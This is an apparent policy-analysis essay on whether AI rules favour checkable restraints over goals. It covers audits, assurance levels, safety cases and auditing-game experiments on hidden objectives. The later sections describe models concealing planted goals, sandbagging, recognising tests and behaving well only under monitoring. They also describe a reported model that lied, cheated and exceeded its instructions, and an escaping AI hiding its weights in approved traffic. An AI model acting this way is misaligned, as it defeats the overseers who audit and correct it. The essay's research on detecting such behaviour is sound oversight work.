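*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) probably contains the clearest statement of claim B by people who influenced a law. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the work. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more about their safety practices and outsiders can test what they publish. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow this advice. But the report argued for verification on the grounds that the public and officials knew too little about what developers were doing. That argument applies as much to tests of a model's dispositions as to restraints, so it does not explain a preference for either.

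According to the EU's Code of Practice, the best ways of making advanced models safe are still changing, which is a reason not to prescribe methods. Karnofsky gave a more political explanation. In his policy discussions, he found that governments can much more easily require something AI developers already do than something none of them does, and that policymakers cared enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry. Consistent with this, Williams and Freund write that eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The form of the laws may therefore owe more to what a few people thought companies would accept in 2023 than to any regulator's comparison of restraints and goals.

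The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's original case for Friendly AI, now favours a different kind of restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. Verification is central because the countries do not trust one another, so they would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The team thought this was technically feasible but that governments lacked the political will.

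MIRI's proposed agreement is consistent with the goals-not-restraints doctrine because it restrains people and governments, and is meant to work before anyone builds an AI that could outwit them. It also relies on the exception Yudkowsky allowed in 2008 for scarce and expensive hardware. The proposal is good evidence that someone may choose a limit because it can be verified, even if they don't believe any limit would contain a superhuman system.

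### What experts and practitioners thought of the measures

Surveys could help distinguish motives if they asked separately whether a measure works and whether it is practical. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), an early survey, did not make this distinction. It asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with fifty statements about what leading developers should do. On average, they agreed with all fifty. About 98% supported outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and safety restrictions on how people use models. Because agreement was so broad, the results give little indication of which measures the experts preferred, or why.

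In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on the effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 measures. The experts considered a broad range of them both effective and feasible. The three rated highest were reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these were effective in each of four areas of risk: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. All three measures give people information, and none directly restrains an AI or shapes its goals. Because the survey asked about those four areas, the ratings are not evidence about containing a system that outthinks its overseers. They suggest that institutions could have adopted popular measures because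 experts believed they would work on the problems of the time.

People who have to carry out the rules can be less enthusiastic about them. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos ran a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 for eight staff at an AI startup that makes training software for industry. The staff discussed fourteen requirements from the EU's AI Act and placed a strategy for meeting each one on a chart of impact against effort.

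Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the chart's low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit". The developers said documentation had negligible benefit beyond compliance. They thought formal risk management served auditors and did little for their own work, since they already looked for risks when they tested and debugged. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources, the condition under which Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning applies.

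The staff viewed automatic logging much more favourably, although an auditor can check a log at least as easily as a risk-management file. The developers already wanted logs to trace errors that customers reported. So the staff objected to requirements that seemed to help only the person checking, not to checkable requirements in general.

The workshop is limited evidence because it covered only one company, whose products were not in the Act's high-risk categories. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher. "Impact" was the staff's own impression, and developers may undervalue a record that mainly helps an investigator after an accident. Their views are also better evidence of how people receive such rules than of why legislators wrote them. A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covered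 161 studies of people working in the industry. It found that companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but often lack the training and support to do the work well. Deng and colleagues urged regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

### Other explanations for the same rules

Cost explains the testimony better than checkability does. Karnofsky said he wanted the most risk reduction for a given amount of harm to the business. Anthropic's revision of its policy is a rough test of the two explanations. The old policy's next security standard corresponded to RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. A published security standard is relatively checkable, so claim B predicts that Anthropic would keep it. Instead, Anthropic moved the standard from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry,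 and kept the weaker security protections it had already paid for.

Cost matters so much partly because companies compete. Anthropic's main stated justification was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Competition also gives checkability a more specific role than claim B does. A company has more reason to accept an expensive limit if it can see that its competitors are obeying it too, and Karnofsky noted that companies find it very hard to know what protections their rivals have. Pachocki and MIRI both looked for measurable limits when trying to bind several parties at once. Checkability seems to have mattered less for promises that a company makes alone.

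Some restraints can be explained by how well they work today, without claim B. Designers introduced filters against weapons-related jailbreaks and limits on outgoing data in response to specific threats, and expected them to work. This explanation fits the paperwork in the startup's "Money Pit" less well.

There is little evidence that fear of liability shaped the rules. When Anthropic put its safety goals in a separate roadmap and described them as non-binding, thezvi asked whether it was trying to avoid violations of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though he didn't claim that it was. Company staff would be unlikely to volunteer such a motive, so their silence is only weak evidence against it. But fear of liability would explain vague wording better than it would explain a preference for restraints.

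The immaturity of alignment methods is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from claim B. Karnofsky gave it as part of the reason for moving away from lists of controls. He could not name an alignment technique and a set of security controls that would make the risk from more capable systems low. He preferred something like the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, with developers free to choose how they show that a product is safe. If this explanation is right, regulators have not required particular goals because nobody knows how to produce them reliably, and they would have the same difficulty even if goals were easy to inspect. The two explanations would lead to different decisions if researchers found a training method that reliably gave models good goals but left no way to confirm the result in any particular model. Regulators guided by claim B would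 still refuse to rely on the method, while regulators who had only been waiting for one that worked would accept it.

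## What auditors can verify about security and deployment restrictions

Claim B assumes that outsiders can check restraints. They can check many of them, but doing so takes more access to a company than most auditors have had.

### How an audit of a control works

Auditors call an individual safeguard a control. A control might be a filter on a model's answers, or a rule that two employees must approve any copying of its weights. Before testing a control, the auditor and the company agree on the scope (the systems and dates the audit will cover) and the criteria (the standards the control has to meet). The auditor then collects evidence, such as software settings, logs, interviews and attempts to bypass the control, and uses it to judge whether the control meets the criteria.

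Auditors examine a control's design and its operation separately. A rule requiring two approvals is badly designed if one administrator can give both. Even a well-designed rule may operate badly, for instance if staff switch it off whenever they are in a hurry. An auditor may be able to judge the design in an afternoon by reading the policy and the settings, but judging the operation requires months of records. American accountants therefore issue two types of report for SOC 2, a common security audit. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date, and Type 2 also covers their operation over a period.

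Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they take samples. Suppose a developer logged 3,000 requests to copy weights last year, and an auditor examines 60 of them at random. If 5% of the requests had lacked a second approval, the chance of finding nothing wrong would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the rule usually works. But if only 1% had lacked it, the auditor would still find nothing wrong more than half the time, and those 30 requests could include one from a thief. A careful thief would also avoid being logged, and then no sample would include the theft.

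An audit's scope can also mislead people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, the auditor might approve a company's main product while a riskier internal model has wider permissions, or might test a filter at a stricter setting than customers get. Brundage and colleagues want many more audits, but they share Scott's worry about officials' maps, warning that it is easy to audit what is "most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

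### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with and without filters; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
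| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of logs; full safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of tests; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware; collusion between several parties |
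| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if people invested in the methods, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027.

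An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect where its practice differs from its documents. Confirming that a company's restraints work as described therefore requires an audit at AAL-2 or above. A million dollars is a small expense for a leading AI company, and months of access to its logs and staff are probably harder to obtain.

Audits also go out of date quickly. A developer can relax a filter or give a model a new tool in a day, and Brundage and colleagues write that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true.

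The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor has ruled out mistakes and deception by the company, not how capable an AI the company's restraints could contain. Even at AAL-4, unknown weaknesses could remain, and a superhuman system would by definition be better than the auditors at finding them.

### What compliance reviews would check

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a review, narrower than a full audit, that establishes whether a company is following its own safety framework. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable.

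The reviewer could work from the framework as written, or translate it into a list of controls and check that the company has implemented each one. A third method is to translate it into processes and judge how mature each process is. The evidence could be of four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts, which show how the company intends to govern itself;
- procedural, such as internal reports on how it puts those intentions into practice;
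- operational, such as interviews about what staff actually do;
- technical, such as the company's code and monitoring systems.

Third-party compliance reviews vary greatly in what they examine and how the company must respond. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm examines only structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay anything, whatever the reviewers find. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and technical experts use all four kinds of evidence, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Either company could truthfully say that a third party had reviewed its compliance, but a reviewer who has seen only organisation charts can hardly confirm that a control exists, let alone that it works.

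Thorough reviews cost money and can also create security risks. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its weights could leak the information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest limiting what each reviewer can see and recording which files reviewers open. They also think reviews may improve security overall by finding problems. Staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about a problem they have kept from their managers, though others may censor themselves.

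Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and OpenAI has promised outside audits of its security controls. Both companies are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the work they manage.

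This gap matters more as AI does more of the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development, completing most of each task while a person supervised and approved the results. If the approver no longer understands the code, the log will still record a human approval, and an auditor who samples it will find nothing wrong.

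Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. If the researchers could not explain it, they would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for AI companies that requires this. It would be a much better test of human oversight than counting approvals, though someone who understands a program in general may still miss a few lines of deliberate sabotage.

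### The dispute over who may audit

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have a further month, until 31 January 2027, to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

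The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it assesses. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks, and customers could mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

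Schellman and A-LIGN both sell audits and would probably gain from rules that excluded cheaper competitors. But people with less to gain have raised similar concerns. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedents of auditors being compromised because the organisation they were auditing had selected, paid or employed them. Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, although several of them work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI. If each of three firms independently has a 30% chance of wrongly passing a weak control, a developer that can try all three and publish only the best result raises the chance of a pass to about 66%.

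Financial auditing offers one model for overseeing auditors. According to the industry group BSA (2024), auditors of American public companies must register with an oversight board, which sets standards for their independence and inspects their firms. Independent cybersecurity audits are generally voluntary but have established standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. For AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. Researchers have tested this change on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

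Stricter rules could have drawbacks, because there are few qualified auditors and, as Desai acknowledges, smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive process. The voluntary standard AEF-1 already lets evaluators show they had a basic level of independence and access, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not require access to the company's code, development process or staff.

Government evaluators would remove the commercial conflict but might introduce a political one. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

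The dispute matters for claim B because a measure is checkable only if the developer would find it hard to fake the evidence, and for most people that evidence will be an auditor's report. If the developer can choose a lenient auditor and narrow the audit's scope, even a simple restraint is harder to check than it looks.

### Safety cases as documents for review

An auditor usually starts with a list of controls and finds out whether each one works as described. The writer of a safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough and has to justify it. Buhl and colleagues divide the document into four parts:

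- the scope, which describes the system and the setting in which the case applies;
- the objectives, which define "safe enough", for example as less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people;
- the arguments, which break the objectives into smaller claims;
- the evidence for those claims.

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer looks for flaws, and a board or regulator decides whether to accept it. The reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports each smaller claim and whether those claims together establish the main one. So if a developer argues that its system is safe because a monitor is running, the reviewer can object that a running monitor might not catch much.

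A safety case is more relevant than a checklist but harder to check. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can usually tell whether a developer has followed a specific rule, whereas each safety case needs its own, partly subjective review. They still prefer safety cases for frontier AI because nobody can yet write rules that would reliably keep the risk acceptable. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case" against the system, as if it were on trial. They want auditors to keep investigating after approving a system, and to revoke the approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

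Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. It records how they removed each hazard or reduced its risk. AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which people use the document merely to rubber-stamp a decision. They also report that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed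 as a replacement for safety cases.

Their criticism is persuasive for security, where a developer can record why it chose each protection and which attack it should stop. It is less persuasive for a model's dispositions, because AI developers know much less about how a training decision affects a model's goals than aircraft engineers know about how a design decision affects the finished wing. A complete record of careful decisions would therefore be weaker evidence about a model than about a wing.

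Feakins and colleagues also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. One reason to keep them apart is that a thief looks for the weakest part of a defence, whereas accidental failures such as metal fatigue involve no adversary. An AI trying to escape would be more like the thief, so years without an accident would be less reassuring than they are for an aircraft.

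### Checking a claim about stolen weights

Suppose a developer claims that it can protect the weights of its best model from a criminal group with ten skilled people, a million dollars and six months, but no help from a government or an employee. The developer relies on encryption, the two-person approval rule and a limit on how much data can leave its servers. This claim is much easier to test than a general promise that the weights are secure, because it describes the thieves precisely.

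An auditor can confirm that the protections are in place by inspecting the servers' settings, finding out who holds the encryption keys, and comparing both with a list of every copy of the weights. The list is the likely weak point, because developers keep many versions of a model and sometimes send weights to a customer's data centre. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well while leaving its stored weights exposed. Without something close to AAL-3 access, the auditor has to trust that the list is complete.

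Auditors can test whether the protections work as described by deliberately trying to break the rules. They can request a copy with only one approval, repeat the attempt at night from an administrator's account, send out more data than the limit allows, and see whether anyone responds to the alarm. Together with a sample of past requests, these tests provide good evidence about the systems and dates examined. They do not cover later software updates, although regular retesting would help. Desai describes a new scheme that combines a SOC 2 report with quarterly retesting of AI agents.

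An auditor can partly calculate whether the protections would stop the criminals. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the limit on unapproved traffic is 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights takes 200 days, slightly longer than the criminals have. But if they can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, copying takes only 50 days. The developer's claim then depends on whether its staff would notice a leak that lasted 50 days, which an auditor could test by staging one.

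Hired attackers can look for routes that nobody thought of. They refute the claim if they get in, but show much less if they fail after two weeks, because the criminals have six months. An auditor can therefore report that a particular team failed with a particular budget, but cannot certify that every group of that size would fail. Past thefts are also useful evidence, but the public record is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues mention at least two frontier AI companies that have lost research secrets to thieves, and think there are probably many cases the public does not know about.

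None of this establishes whether the same protections would contain a superhuman system. Clymer and colleagues treat the security of the weights against people as an assumption about the setting, which the developer must justify before analysing how its AI might behave. The rest of the safety case must establish a separate claim, that the weights will not leave the server. An AI trying to escape would already be inside the defences. It might have written some of the software that enforces the data limit, or it might hide pieces of its weights in approved traffic to customers.

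An auditor could list these routes and confirm that the developer had considered them, but would have no standard for judging whether the list was complete and no attackers as capable as the AI to test it. The auditor could still check that the developer had run experiments on weaker systems and reported them honestly. Extending those results to a superhuman system would be a scientific judgement that even full access to the company's records could not settle.

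Auditors can therefore check restraints as well as claim B assumes only if they have enough access and independence, and only when checking whether the restraints are in place and operating.

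## Experiments on verifying an AI system's goals

Claim B also assumes that an AI's goals are much harder for outsiders to check than restraints. This is true if outsiders can only talk to the AI. But since 2025, investigators with more access have uncovered hidden goals that other researchers deliberately trained into models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model because of how it behaved in alignment tests.

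### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it, on average, in one test out of a hundred. The chance of it passing a thousand tests undetected would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a thousand clean tests would be very strong evidence that a model has no such objective.

Now suppose that half of the models with hidden objectives can recognise every test and behave perfectly in it. Those models would always pass, so a clean record can at most halve the odds that a model has a hidden objective. Someone who started at even odds would still think there was at least a one in three chance that the model had a hidden objective, however many tests of the same kind were added. If all models with hidden objectives could recognise the tests, a clean record would be worthless, as Seth and Sankarapu argued.

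A model can also pass an audit without hiding anything, because nobody creates the conditions that trigger the unwanted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never posed as an Anthropic researcher could question such a model at length and find nothing wrong.

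Behavioural tests are much better at showing that a model has a bad disposition than that it lacks one, since one clear lie can be enough. Besides asking ordinary questions, investigators can search the training data, make the model write in unusual formats, or examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text).

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a secret into a model and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's secret objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting the graders' mistakes.

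Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents describing errors that the graders supposedly made, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and found that it also exploited others it had only read about. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective from people who asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the data, attacked the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can sometimes interpret. One technique from this work was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to conceal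 the objective when speaking as the assistant, but could reveal it when speaking as someone else.

The game suggests that access to the weights and data matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents about the errors the model exploited. A developer whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents. In another 2025 game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, investigators who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were sandbagging.

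People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI investigator, which can start afresh on each attempt. The benchmark has 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

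Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have each behaviour, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One method trained the models to imitate answers that did not disclose the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did. Combining the methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

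The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have since outperformed. It made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the target to continue, written by another AI | 58.0% |
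| Many attempts to make the target write the user's message, set up by another AI | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the target's answers, written by another AI | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester of AI behaviour | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked from outside the target, by getting it to write things it would not normally write. Tools that used the target's activations helped a little with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the investigator slightly worse on models that had learned through penalties to conceal. Trying to make targets more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

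Even good evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. Petri's summaries plainly described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

The most worrying result is the 22.2% average success rate on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then been penalised for confessing. The average on the easiest models was 51.3%. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models.

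In some ways these figures overstate the investigator's ability. It had ten guesses and knew that somebody had planted a behaviour. Every target had one, so the results don't show how often it would have wrongly reported one in a model without any. However, a stronger investigator with more time would probably do better. Several of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than to goals, so an auditor might miss a model's growing pep and still notice a plan to sabotage research, or the other way round.

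### Detecting lies from activations

A model that lies when it denies having an objective may have different activations from an honest model that gives the same answer. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations from statements they know to be honest or dishonest, then test on new ones.

Early results varied a lot with model size. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached over 90% accuracy on some larger ones. It also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, so no single internal signal corresponds to lying. Seth and Sankarapu cite stronger results from another experiment, in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging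 1% of honest ones.

A probe can score well overall and still detect few cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. Even at 2%, an honest agent would set off at least one false alarm in about 64% of 50-turn tasks if the errors were independent.

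Gemini wrote the reports, but the researchers used this probe on an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They replayed Gemini's work through that model and examined its activations. An outsider could do this without access to Google's systems, but the method can't reveal a belief of Gemini's that left no trace in the text.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight models that had learned to deny their planted goals. They had trained the probes on as many as 152,980 conversations, nearly all of which showed whether the last statement was true. Each model lied when it denied its real goal and told the truth when it denied goals it did not have. A reader could not tell the two kinds of denial apart from the words alone.

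The probes separated them well for five of the eight models, scoring between 90.4% and 99.7%, where guessing would score 50%. They scored 81% and 83% on two others. On the last model, which had learned to underperform at mathematics, they scored only 63%, but this rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal.

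One of the eight models was built to test this idea. If its instructions identified the user as a business customer, it steered conversations about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. It behaved normally with free users.

| User | False denials caught | Honest denials wrongly flagged | Chance of a hidden goal after passing the probe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
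| Business customer | 94% | 2% | 6% |
| Free user | 2% | 2% | 50% |

The last column is calculated using Bayes' rule. When talking to a business customer, a model with the goal passes the probe 6% of the time and a model without it passes 98% of the time, so passing is strong evidence that a model doesn't have the goal. With a free user, both pass 98% of the time, so the result is not evidence either way. An auditor who didn't know about the two kinds of customer could run the probe with a free user and have no way of noticing the mistake.

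A probe of this kind therefore detects when a model's statement conflicts with what the model internally represents as true at that moment. It can't detect a goal that the model doesn't represent itself as having. The network in Yudkowsky's story, which was meant to spot tanks but sorted photographs by the weather, had no such conflict for a probe to detect.

The experiment had other advantages that a real audit would lack. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could identify from the model's private reasoning, which made the labels more reliable but may have left out the subtlest cases. They also set each alarm threshold using denials they knew to be honest. Cooney and colleagues, who made seven of the eight models, had earlier found probes ineffective on hidden goals, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the probe.

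The researchers did about as well with a much simpler method. They compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, without examining its activations. The median score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most flexible probe. If this holds for other models, an auditor might get much of the benefit of probes from output probabilities, which a developer could provide without handing over its weights.

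Probes need more access, because someone has to run the model, record its activations and train a probe on them. Seth and Sankarapu note that independent evaluators do not have this access under current rules. Such access would also go beyond the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, the only one that was achievable in January 2026.

### Goals that nobody planted

None of these experiments gives a detection rate for objectives that arise by accident. Researchers can calculate a success rate for planted objectives because they know how many they planted, but they don't know how many accidental objectives they miss. Similarly, customs officers who find 90% of the packages their colleagues hide don't know what share of smugglers they catch.

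There is some reason to think that planted and accidental objectives are too different for the rates to carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small and interpretable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Their success rates more than halved between the easiest and hardest ways of planting and concealing the same 14 behaviours. An accidental objective would come from yet another process, and might be harder or easier to find than any of the planted behaviours.

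Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to testing dishonesty that they had not planted. They asked models from Chinese developers 90 politically sensitive questions on which such models are known to make false statements. On every model except the smallest, all their probes scored at least 98% at separating false answers from truthful ones. This is encouraging because the falsehoods came from the developers' own training. But the researchers already knew which subjects to ask about and could compare the answers with the facts. When a model's objective is unknown, nobody has a list of subjects to ask about or an independent record of the objective to check the answers against.

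Auditing games with planted objectives can still eliminate weak methods, because a method that fails to find planted objectives is unlikely to find accidental ones reliably. The games could also test whether an audit team is competent. A regulator might give the team a few models with planted objectives alongside the real one, and disregard its verdict on the real model if it missed the planted objectives.

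### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already make decisions using evidence about models' dispositions. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

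Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a significant loss for OpenAI. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A company would be unlikely to give that up for tests it regarded as a formality.

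This counts against the idea that evidence about goals is too vague to act on. But the tests found observable bad behaviour, and OpenAI did not have to establish that a model had no hidden objectives, which is harder. It also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back a product that lies to customers and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also judged its own model by its own standard, so an outsider could confirm that the company did not release the model, but not that the standard was sound.

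OpenAI also requires some models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely as coding agents, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For a release on this scale, OpenAI considers the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment, and writes, "There is no substitute for this." It monitors every internal use of the model's tools, but treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and a source of information.

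### Models that recognise tests

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

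But Apollo found that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The thousand clean tests had the same problem, and here it affects a model that hundreds of thousands of people or more could use.

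OpenAI tried to keep models from recognising that they were being tested by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model said it suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is better evidence than a contrived test would provide, though it can't exclude cases where a model recognised the test and didn't mention it.

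Bad results can also be less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it could attack outside software projects. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the setting is simulated, the results are notably weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

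A model's good behaviour can mislead even if the model does not believe it is being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. For example, a model might follow a user's instructions because a monitor could catch it disobeying. Its good behaviour would then depend on the monitor, so a test with the monitor running would show that monitoring restrains the model but reveal little about the model's goals.

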